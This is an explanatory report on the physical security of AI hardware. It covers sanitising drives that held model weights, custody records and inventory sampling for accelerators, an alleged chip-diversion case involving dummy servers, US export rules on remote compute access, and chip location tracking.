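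In their public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard define three methods:

| Method | How it works | Whom it stops | Can the device store data afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location that the user can address, or resets the device | Somebody using the normal interface and simple tools | Yes |
| Purge | Uses the device's own erase commands, cryptographic erasure or, on some older magnetic disks, a strong magnetic field | Somebody with a state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
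| Destroy | Burns, melts or disintegrates the device | Somebody with a state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

They assume that a state could have such a laboratory, so clearing isn't enough for valuable weights.

Overwriting is a particularly poor way to erase a solid-state drive because the drive has more storage than its user can reach. It sets aside spare cells to replace worn ones, and old data can remain in them. In an example from the draft, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but the user can reach only 900 GB. Overwriting all 900 GB could leave up to 124 GB untouched, enough for 124 billion weights at one byte each. Repeating the overwrite doesn't help much, and the draft advises against the old practice of making many passes.

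Physical destruction can also leave data recoverable. The draft recommends avoiding shredding and pulverising except for the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much in a small area. If a flash chip holds 128 GB on 100 square millimetres, a fragment two millimetres square holds about 5 GB. Reading it would take a very capable laboratory, but a state that wanted the weights might have one. A magnetic field does not erase flash memory, and a bullet hole, which the draft also mentions, may leave most of a drive readable.

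### When erasing the key is enough

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the encrypted data in place. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything written to its main storage area with a media key stored on the drive. When it receives the erase command, it destroys that key, or a second key that encrypts the first, in a fraction of a second. Overwriting a 15 TB drive once at 5 GB a second takes 50 minutes.

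Without the key, an attacker has to break the encryption. How hard this is depends on the weaker of its two parts:

effort to recover the data = min(strength of the key, strength of the encryption method)

The method is sound only under certain conditions, which Chandramouli and Hibbard set out in the draft:

- The encryption was on before any sensitive data reached the drive. If nobody knows whether it was, the operator has to use another method.
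- The operator knows where the drive stores its keys, and the drive can erase those places.
- No copy of the key survives elsewhere, such as in a backup.
- If the command destroys only the second key, the encryption protecting the media key is strong enough.
- The drive has a clearly documented command for the purpose.

Copies of a deleted key are hard to rule out in a large cluster, where a central key server may hold the keys for thousands of drives and back itself up every night. A key the operator deletes today could still be on last month's backup. The operator should therefore keep key backups separate from other backups, give them a short expiry date, and not treat the erasure as complete until the last copy has expired.

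Buyers also have to trust the drive's firmware. The draft includes a sample statement that a manufacturer might publish about its cryptographic erasure. The hypothetical drive in the sample keeps its device logs after the erasure. If it finds a defect in a location where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location and can still report success. An operator should ask what a real drive does in this case, because a success message is otherwise weak evidence that the key is gone.

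Reading the drive after a cryptographic erase doesn't show that every copy of the old key is gone. The read would probably return meaningless data, which shows only that the drive no longer uses that key.

### Choosing where a part goes

For each part, the operator has to answer several questions in order:

1. What is the most sensitive data that the part could hold? If nobody knows, assume weights or keys.
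2. Does the part work well enough to purge?
3. Will it stay under the operator's control? In the draft, a part sent for repair stays under control if the contract protects the confidentiality of its data. A part exchanged under warranty does not, because it never comes back.
4. Is it worth more than the cost of erasing, testing and selling it?
5. Does a warranty or lease require its return?

The answers lead to one of four routes:

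| Route | When it makes sense | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Redeployment | The part works and another machine needs it | Purge it, unless it stays with the same project |
| Resale | The part works and has a good price, and a purge is adequate for its data | Purge it, remove labels that reveal its past use, and check the buyer |
| Vendor return | A warranty or lease requires it, and a purge is adequate for its data | Purge it and save proof that the purge worked |
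| Destruction | The part won't purge, or its data is too valuable to risk a faulty purge | Purge it if possible, then destroy it |

Export law also limits who may buy accelerators, as the next section explains.

A drive that has held complete weights should stay in the protected hall until it wears out, and the operator should then destroy it. By definition, a purge makes data infeasible to recover, but according to the draft, users may be unable to find out how a drive carries out its erase command. If the firmware is faulty, reselling the drive for a few thousand dollars could give a stranger a complete model. The operator can purge and resell drives that held only public data or ordinary software.

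### One rack, part by part

Suppose an operator retires a rack of eight liquid-cooled Supermicro servers that trained a protected model. Supermicro lists 64 Nvidia B300 accelerators for such a rack, with 18.4 TB of accelerator memory in total. Supermicro's *Air & Liquid-Cooled B300 Systems* (2025) lists the parts in each server, and the rack totals are eight times those figures. In this example, every drive bay is full and all the parts work except two data drives.

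| Parts | What they may hold | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 64 data drives | Checkpoints | Purge the 62 working drives and reuse them in the same hall; destroy the two that failed |
| 16 boot drives | Operating system, logs, passwords | Purge, then destroy |
| 64 accelerators | Firmware and settings | Switch off, reinstall the manufacturer's firmware, sell |
| 256 memory modules | Nothing, once the power is off | Sell with the servers |
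| 64 network adapters | Firmware and settings | Reset, reinstall firmware, sell with the servers |
| 16 data processing units | Firmware, and an operating system with its own logs and keys | Purge and sell if NVIDIA's statement explains how; otherwise destroy |
| 8 management controllers and 8 security chips | Passwords, addresses, keys | Erase the settings and keys, reinstall firmware, sell with the servers |
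| 32 power supplies | Firmware | Sell with the servers |

Cutting the power clears the 18.4 TB of accelerator memory and up to 64 TB of main memory, so the 80 drives need the most attention. The servers should go to the erasing bench with their drives in place, because a loose drive is easier to lose than a whole server.

A data processing unit is a network card with its own processor, and staff can easily mistake it for an ordinary adapter. It can run software and store keys, so a technician who erases only the server's drives might leave those keys on the card when it is sold. The 64 network adapters are less of a concern, but Supermicro describes them as integrated into the server, so if one can't be reset, the operator may have to remove a larger assembly.

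The rack's network switches also store their configurations, so someone who buys a switch that hasn't been reset could learn addresses and account names from it. Even if the reset appears to work, the operator should change the passwords and revoke the switch's certificates so that any details left on it are of little use.

Tools that erase a whole server rarely deal with all of this. In its manual for another eight-GPU server, Supermicro points owners to a secure deletion tool for storage devices. The operator should check whether such a tool sends the drive's own purge command or only overwrites the space the user can reach. The operator also needs a separate procedure for the management controller, security chip and network hardware.

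### Parts that no longer work

A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, but its flash chips may be intact. Someone could recover the data by repairing the controller or by removing the chips and reading them directly. Self-encryption gives limited protection, because the key is also inside the drive. According to the draft, destruction may be the only option for a device in this condition.

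An operator can prepare for drive failure by adding a second layer of encryption in the server, with a key that is never stored on the drive. If the drive fails, the operator can destroy this external key, which makes the data unreadable even if the drive no longer responds. NIST confirms that the final revision covers when externally managed keys may be acceptable for cryptographic erasure. The draft is cautious about software encryption because many products leave keys on the drive itself. For weights, it is sensible to destroy both the external key and the drive. Destroying the key first protects the data until the drive is destroyed.

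If a server board's management controller won't start, nobody can erase the passwords on it, but the operator can change those passwords everywhere else and withdraw any certificates the board used. The board's Trusted Platform Module may also hold keys that unlock drives. Before the board leaves the site, the operator should make sure those keys no longer open anything, or remove the chip and destroy it. Drives need stricter rules than boards because the operator can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but can't do anything comparable for stolen model weights.

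A partly failed drive may seem healthy after the purge but have areas that its interface can no longer reach. The draft therefore separates verification, which checks that the erasing technique finished, from validation, which decides whether the result is good enough. For example, a working magnetic eraser will complete its cycle normally on a solid-state drive, but the result should fail validation. An operator should also treat a drive with unexplained errors as failed, even if its purge command reports success.

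### When the vendor wants the part back

Warranties often require customers to return a failed part in exchange for a new one. If the part is a drive that can't be purged, the operator can't follow both the warranty and its own rule to destroy such drives. A storekeeper who discovers this conflict after the replacement arrives will be under pressure to send the drive back, since the vendor may charge for parts it doesn't receive.

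The purchase contract should settle whether the customer can keep parts that hold sensitive data. NVIDIA sells media retention services that let customers keep eligible parts because of the sensitive data in their memory. One version covers solid-state drives and is available only for NVIDIA's own DGX systems, while a more comprehensive version covers DGX systems and network switches. An operator with NVIDIA accelerators in another company's servers should ask the server maker for similar terms.

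Keeping failed drives adds little to the cost of a large fleet. The 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example would need 12,500 servers of eight, with 125,000 drives if each server had ten. If 1 per cent of the drives failed each year and a new one cost $3,000, buying 1,250 replacements instead of claiming them under warranty would cost $3.75 million a year. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the $1.4 billion a year that the fleet costs to own and run.

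Applying the same rule to accelerators would be very expensive. If the operator replaces 5,000 a year and each costs $40,000, keeping every failed module would cost $200 million a year. Accelerator memory loses the weights when the power is cut, so a failed accelerator can normally go back to the vendor once the operator has dealt with its settings and keys. An operator that believes it must destroy accelerators should first ask the manufacturer exactly what their non-volatile memory holds. Destroying failed modules only from the most sensitive hall would cost far less than applying the rule to the whole fleet.

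### Erasing rented storage

A customer that rents storage from a cloud provider can't access the drives directly and may not know which ones held its data. According to the draft, cryptographic erasure may be the only practical way to purge such storage. The customer should therefore encrypt its weights with a key it controls before uploading them, and destroy all copies of that key when it leaves the provider.

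A drive may also hold several customers' data, so the provider can't purge the whole drive when one of them leaves. If each customer's portion has its own key, the provider can destroy the departing customer's key instead. Chandramouli and Hibbard still prefer to sanitize the whole device whenever possible, because data may have spread beyond its intended area. A customer with valuable weights should ask for drives it doesn't share, and for their serial numbers when the provider retires them.

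### Closing the custody record

The custody record ends when the operator can show what happened to each numbered part. For a purged part, the evidence starts with a certificate. Under the draft, the certificate should list the manufacturer, model and serial number, the device's type and source, the method and technique, the tool and its version, and the verification method. It should also give the part's destination, if known, and the name, position, contact details and signature of whoever checked it, with the date and place. Software can fill in most of these fields when a technician scans the label.

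Destruction needs a witness because nobody can erase or inspect the part again afterwards. A workable procedure for the two failed drives is as follows:

1. Two people scan both drives against the custody record and seal them in a numbered container.
2. At the destruction machine, a witness who did not pack the container checks the seal and scans the drives again.
3. The witness watches each drive go in and inspects what comes out. If the pieces are larger than the operator's limit, the destruction isn't finished.
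4. The machine operator and the witness sign a certificate that lists both serial numbers.
5. The recycler signs for the sealed remains, and the operator files the receipt with the certificate.

Destroying drives on site avoids sending readable ones by road. Since small fragments can still hold data, the operator can use a recycler that melts them to recover the metal, and ask it to confirm that they have been melted. If intact drives have to travel, they need the same precautions as a delivery of new accelerators.

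The recycler's receipt shows that the recycler received the material but not that it destroyed anything. A receipt for "200 kilograms of mixed drives" also can't close the record of any particular drive. A certificate of destruction from the same company is stronger evidence, though the company could earn more by selling a working drive than by melting it. The operator should send its own witness to watch the destruction of drives that held model weights. For less sensitive equipment, unannounced visits may be enough.

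The last step is to compare serial numbers, because matching totals can hide a missing drive. The example rack contained 80 drives, of which 62 went back into service and 18 went for destruction. Suppose the destruction certificates also list 18 drives, but one of the serial numbers isn't in the rack's record. One of the rack's drives is therefore unaccounted for. A technician may have replaced it during a repair without recording the swap, or somebody may have taken it and put an old drive in the container to keep the count right. The missing drive's record stays open, in the "missing" state, until somebody finds the drive.

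Chandramouli and Hibbard point out in the draft that if an organisation tracks storage devices only at the place where it erases them, the certificates show which devices it erased but not whether it erased all of them. The organisation therefore has to compare the certificates with a record of every drive that entered the rack, including replacements.

When selling accelerators, the operator should also remove each module's identity key from the list its verifier accepts. Otherwise, a module later brought back into the building, perhaps with altered hardware, could still pass attestation as one of the operator's own.

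## Checking that the hardware matches the records

Custody records become inaccurate even at honest sites, for example when a technician forgets to log a swap or a storekeeper puts a module on the wrong shelf. An operator therefore has to compare its records with the hardware regularly. It should both look for each item in the records and look up the record for each item on site, because the two checks find different kinds of error.

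### Counting in both directions

In a record-to-machine check, the checker picks a serial number from the records, goes to the recorded location and scans whatever is there. This finds missing items but can't find items that have no record, because the checker only looks for things on the list.

To check from machine to record, the checker starts with an object in the building and looks up its serial number. This finds items that nobody recorded, such as a test unit on loan from a manufacturer or, much worse, a small computer hidden behind a switch. The checker needs a list of places rather than parts, and it should include cupboards, empty rack slots and anywhere else that supposedly contains nothing.

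Suppose the records place accelerator AC-771 in bay 14 of the parts store, but the bay contains AC-309, which the operator sold last year. A checker who starts from the records and looks for each item would find that AC-771 is not in its bay. A checker who starts from the hardware and looks up each item in the records would find that AC-309 should not be there. If AC-309 were in a disused cupboard instead, only the check that starts from the hardware could find it, and only if the checker opened the cupboard.

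Parts also move during a count. The fleet in the earlier example replaces about 14 accelerators a day, so a five-day count would produce around 70 false discrepancies if nobody allowed for repairs. The usual solution is to copy the records at a fixed time, count against the copy, and then account for every handover since then. Someone who doesn't keep the records should choose what to check and reveal the choice only when the count begins.

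### How large a sample needs to be

At two minutes an item, one person would need over 3,300 hours to check 100,000 accelerators by hand. Checking a random sample is much quicker, but the chance of detecting a loss depends on how many items are missing.

Suppose *m* items are missing from a list of *N*, and the checker picks *n* at random. Each missing item escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N so, as with altered units in a delivery, all *m* escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)ᵐ. This gives:

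chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

The formula treats the missing items as independent, which isn't quite true, but the real chance of finding one is only very slightly higher. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample has to be:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

For a fleet of 100,000, this gives the following sample sizes:

| Missing accelerators | Checks needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
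| 1,000 | About 300 | 10 hours |
| 100 | About 2,950 | 98 hours |
| 10 | About 25,900 | 863 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | 3,167 hours |

If auditors check a sample of 300 accelerators and find none missing, that is good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the fleet is missing. But at $40,000 per accelerator, 1 per cent of this fleet is worth $40 million. A manager told that an audit found no discrepancies should therefore ask how large a loss it could have missed.

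The checker also has to pick serial numbers individually. Checking every accelerator in 26 per cent of the racks would involve less walking, but if a thief emptied part of a single rack, the check would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding the loss. Picking 25,900 accelerators individually avoids this problem, although with 72 to a rack, the checker would have to visit practically every rack in the building.

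The formula holds only if the checker always recognises a missing item. If the checker only reads labels and half of the missing accelerators have convincing copies in their place, the sample has to be about twice as large. If all of them have copies, reading labels will not reveal the loss, however large the sample is.

### Electronic counts

Software can query every running accelerator within minutes, and attestation makes the responses hard to forge. This largely removes the need to rely on samples when checking installed hardware. In its briefing on data-centre security, WilmerHale advises operators to keep a current inventory of hardware, firmware, connections, vendors and support arrangements. Software can collect some of this information during the same check.

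An electronic count covers only accelerators that are switched on and connected. If 97,000 of the 100,000 accelerators respond, the other 3,000 are spares, failed modules, parts in quarantine, and perhaps a few stolen ones. Checking all 3,000 by hand takes 100 hours, much less than the 863 hours needed to find ten missing items by sampling the whole fleet, and it concentrates on the parts that are easiest to steal.

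The 97,000 accelerators that answered still need some physical checks, because a valid answer over the network doesn't show that the chip is in the recorded rack. A checker can choose a tray that is already out of service for maintenance and have a technician disconnect it. The serial numbers recorded for that tray, and no others, should then disappear from the count. Checking a sample of 300 accelerators this way takes a few more days and would probably reveal the problem if 1 per cent of the recorded locations were wrong.

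Somebody should also look inside a few machines for parts the software can't detect. If the people who run the counting software are under suspicion, an outsider needs to run the count with separate equipment.

### When the holder may be deceiving the inspector

An operator that checks its own stock wants an accurate result, but in an export control check, the company holding the accelerators may be the one that diverted them. Diversion means moving export-controlled hardware to a user, place or purpose that its licence or the law does not allow. The company also controls the building, the records and the network, and it usually knows when the inspector is coming.

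A US prosecution from 2026 shows what an inspector may face. In March, the US Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

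Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The Department puts the value of servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more.

According to the indictment, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, in places where the buyer was supposedly storing the real servers. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly put serial-number labels on the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

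The Department stresses that all of these are allegations. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. It also notes that Supermicro is not a defendant. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive in March. No court has found either Liaw or Chang guilty.

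If the allegations are right, an inspector could have scanned every label in the warehouse and found nothing wrong. Trying to start the servers is a much better way to find dummies. If half of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing five at random gives a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.5⁵). If all of them are dummies, testing one is enough. The inspector should choose the boxes, watch somebody open them, and have each server sign a new random number with its identity key. The warehouse needs a suitable power supply, but identifying a server takes much less power than running a training job on it.

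The inspector should also ask why the servers are in boxes. Accelerators lose value quickly, so a customer that stores hundreds of millions of dollars' worth for months needs a good explanation, such as a delayed grid connection. The inspector can check that explanation with the electricity company.

### What US export rules require

The main US rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one of several law firms' summaries.

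The rules cover advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. How they apply depends largely on where a company is based. In the table below, a "restricted company" is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

| What the holder or seller wants to do | What it normally needs |
|---|---|
| Export accelerators to a restricted company, even at a site in another country | A licence |
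| Send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfer them within one of these countries | A licence, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or ultimate parent and somebody files the required reports |
| Send them to the United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities |
| Supply a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies remote use of more than a set amount of computing power | A licence |
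| Start providing that much remote use from accelerators already in a foreign data centre | Authorisation from BIS |

The entry for the Emirates comes from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and isn't in BIS's own summary of the rule. An operator planning a shipment to the Emirates should check the full text of the rule.

The limit on remote use is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or only about 94 servers with eight chips each. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt.

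An accelerator can come under a new licence requirement without leaving its rack. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty falls on the foreign data centre's owner or operator if a later change of customers takes it over the limit. A custody record that tracks only location doesn't show this change. For machines abroad, the operator should add the licence number and the permitted users and purpose to the record, and have someone compare them with the customer list whenever it changes.

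Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers, including who owns or controls them, and keep the answers. Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both explain that if a data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is in the same position as one that knew of a forbidden use. Shipping in that case would be unwise. Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

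The exception for US-owned recipients in the five countries requires reports, which Katten describes as monthly. Katten says the recipients must file them, but Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the goods must. Before the first shipment, the sender and the recipient should agree, with legal advice, which of them will file.

#### Selling used accelerators

These rules also limit who may buy a retired accelerator. Before selling one abroad, the operator has to check the destination, the buyer's ultimate parent and how the buyer plans to use it. A sale to a broker in the same US city is not normally an export, but the seller can still break the law if it knows the broker will illegally ship the accelerator abroad. For a large order, the operator should ask for the final user's name and contact that company directly.

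The buyer's status can also change between order and delivery. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, to its Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Exporters normally need a licence to supply companies on this list, so sellers should check it again on the day the goods leave.

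Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* describes BIS guidance from May 2026, which advised companies to keep records for at least five years. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of advanced hardware if they followed the export regulations. It predates the November rule, so operators can't rely on it as permission for a transfer that now needs a licence.

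The November rule may change too, though operators have to comply with it in the meantime. BIS issued it as an interim rule and is accepting comments until January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to extend its authority to such rentals. A court might therefore have to decide whether BIS already had that authority.

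### The end of the validated end-user programme

For two years, the US let overseas data centres apply for approval to receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export. This data-centre validated end-user programme began in October 2024. The review covered physical security and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export*. Approved companies could move chips within a country only to another of their own authorised sites.

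Applicants also had to accept reporting duties and on-site inspections by US officials, as Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reported. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme. BIS can still attach conditions to individual licences, but overseas operators have lost a standard way to get easier access to chips by securing their sites well. They still have good reasons to invest in physical security, though the export rules now focus on who owns and uses the computing power.

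### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require a way to detect diversion after export. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

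The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version didn't require manufacturers to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a holder with enough warning can move evidence. The Supermicro case supports the objection, since Sun and the broker allegedly prepared the dummies shortly before the inspection. But a surprise inspection alone wouldn't expose dummies already in place, so inspectors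 also need functional tests.

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also limits the mechanisms to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. If the final version keeps this wording, a dispute about whether location tracking works could become a legal argument over whether the Department may require it.

### Estimating location from network delay

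One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two machines. Suppose a chip should be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A trusted computer in Singapore sends it a new random number, and the signed answer arrives 3 milliseconds later, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. At the speed of light in empty space, which no signal can exceed, the limit would be 450 kilometres. An answer from the Chinese province of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds at that speed, or 20 through fibre.

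The chip has to sign the answer with a key that never leaves it, or the holder could use an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in its place. If that computer instead forwards the message to a chip in China, the extra distance increases the delay. The holder can add delay but can't remove it, so a distant chip can't appear to be close.

A nearby chip can still appear distant, because cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. An answer after 25 milliseconds is consistent with a chip anywhere within 2,500 kilometres, including in Hainan. To narrow the area, the checking computer can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, or computers in several cities can each run the test, which places the chip where their circles overlap.

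Even a good result only places the chip within a region. A circle of 300 kilometres around Singapore covers parts of three countries and many warehouses. The result also doesn't show who owns the chip or who is using it, so it can't reveal a restricted company renting computing power from abroad, which is the main subject of the November rule.

A chip that is switched off or in a box can't respond. A chip that doesn't respond may have been diverted, but it may also be under repair, without power or stored as a spare. With 100,000 accelerators, hundreds might not respond on an ordinary day. The authorities would need a rule for following up, such as a visit if a chip hasn't responded for more than 30 days and the holder can't produce it.

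Checking location remotely is also a problem at highly secure sites. Thiergart and colleagues require the SL5 network to have no external connections, so an outside computer couldn't reach its accelerators. Adding a connection just to report their location would weaken the protection of the model weights. An on-site inventory suits these sites better, and the committee's version of the Chip Security Act would permit one if the Commerce Department chose it.

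#### Objections from manufacturers and on privacy grounds

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

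Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than Foster's recollection. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require neocloud customers (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland doesn't explain how the software determines location or how well it resists a dishonest customer. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but independent testers still need to find out whether the software can catch a determined smuggler.

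Tracking systems raise privacy objections because regular signals from every chip could show a manufacturer or a government where a customer is expanding and when its machines are idle. Customers outside the US may also fear that a channel for location checks could later carry a command to switch the chips off. Any extra channel also gives attackers something to exploit.

Careful design can reduce the first concern. A network-delay test needs only the chip's identity, a random number, a signature and a time. An independent body could run the test, report whether the chip is in the permitted region, and delete the measurements. The fear of a remote off switch is harder to address because customers can't easily inspect the firmware. They would need a manufacturer's commitment and outside experts who could examine the code.

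### What certificates and tests establish

Customers, insurers and governments can rarely count an operator's accelerators themselves, so they rely on outside assessments, which vary greatly in what they cover.

| Assessment | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 1 | An auditor considers the company's controls suitably designed on a particular date | Whether staff follow them |
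| SOC 2, type 2 | The controls also worked over a period, often six to twelve months, in the cases the auditor tested | Anything outside the scope or the period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has a working system for identifying and managing information-security risks | How strong a particular wall, lock or seal is |
| Government accreditation | A room met the government's rules when an official approved it | Whether each accelerator inside is the one on record |
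| Unannounced physical test | How guards, doors and staff responded to a real attempt to get in | Other routes, attackers and times of day |

Both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover physical access, but neither sets a minimum wall thickness or requires a two-person rule. In a SOC 2 examination, the company describes its system and controls, and the auditor reports on them. For an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the company chooses controls based on its risks and must justify leaving out any on the standard's list. A site with good badge procedures could obtain both the report and the certificate without keeping an inventory of its spare parts.

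The scope matters most in rented buildings, because an AI company's SOC 2 report may exclude the data centre's landlord. The customer then needs the landlord's report too. A customer should check that the reports name the right building, cover recent months and include the parts store and loading dock. It should also read the exceptions, where the auditor lists controls that failed. A type 2 report with a few exceptions and sensible corrections can be more informative than a certificate.

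Government accreditation is stricter than either, and more independent than a company's accreditation of its own Red Zone.

#### Running an unannounced test

A physical test can reveal weaknesses that don't appear in documents, such as a guard who lets in anyone who looks official. The testers need written permission from both the operator and the building's owner, a contact who can confirm that permission at any hour, and firm limits on what they may touch. They should never surprise armed guards, so at an armed site the head of security has to know in advance when the test will happen and supervise the guards on duty. This makes the test safer but less realistic.

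The operator should record how far the testers got, when somebody first noticed them and how long the response took. A single success shows a weakness, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the controls work. If guards stop all ten attempts, the true success rate for similar attempts could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of ten failures in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

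An operator can test its inventory count in the same way. The security manager and a witness secretly move ten spare accelerators to a locked room, seal a list of the serial numbers, and wait for the next count. If the checkers report eight missing, the count detects roughly 80 per cent of such losses, although ten items are too few for a precise estimate. If they report none, the count probably detects few such losses, if any, and the operator has learned this without losing any hardware.

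#### Whether AI laws require physical checks

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes physical security measures for the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to restrict physical access to data centres to people who need it, and to inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. These measures are meant to protect unreleased model weights, so they don't amount to a stock count of accelerators.

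California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The law refers to cybersecurity practices and doesn't require an independent audit of the building. A customer that wants an outsider to count the accelerators therefore has to put this in its contract, along with the right to choose the sample and to see the machines switched on.
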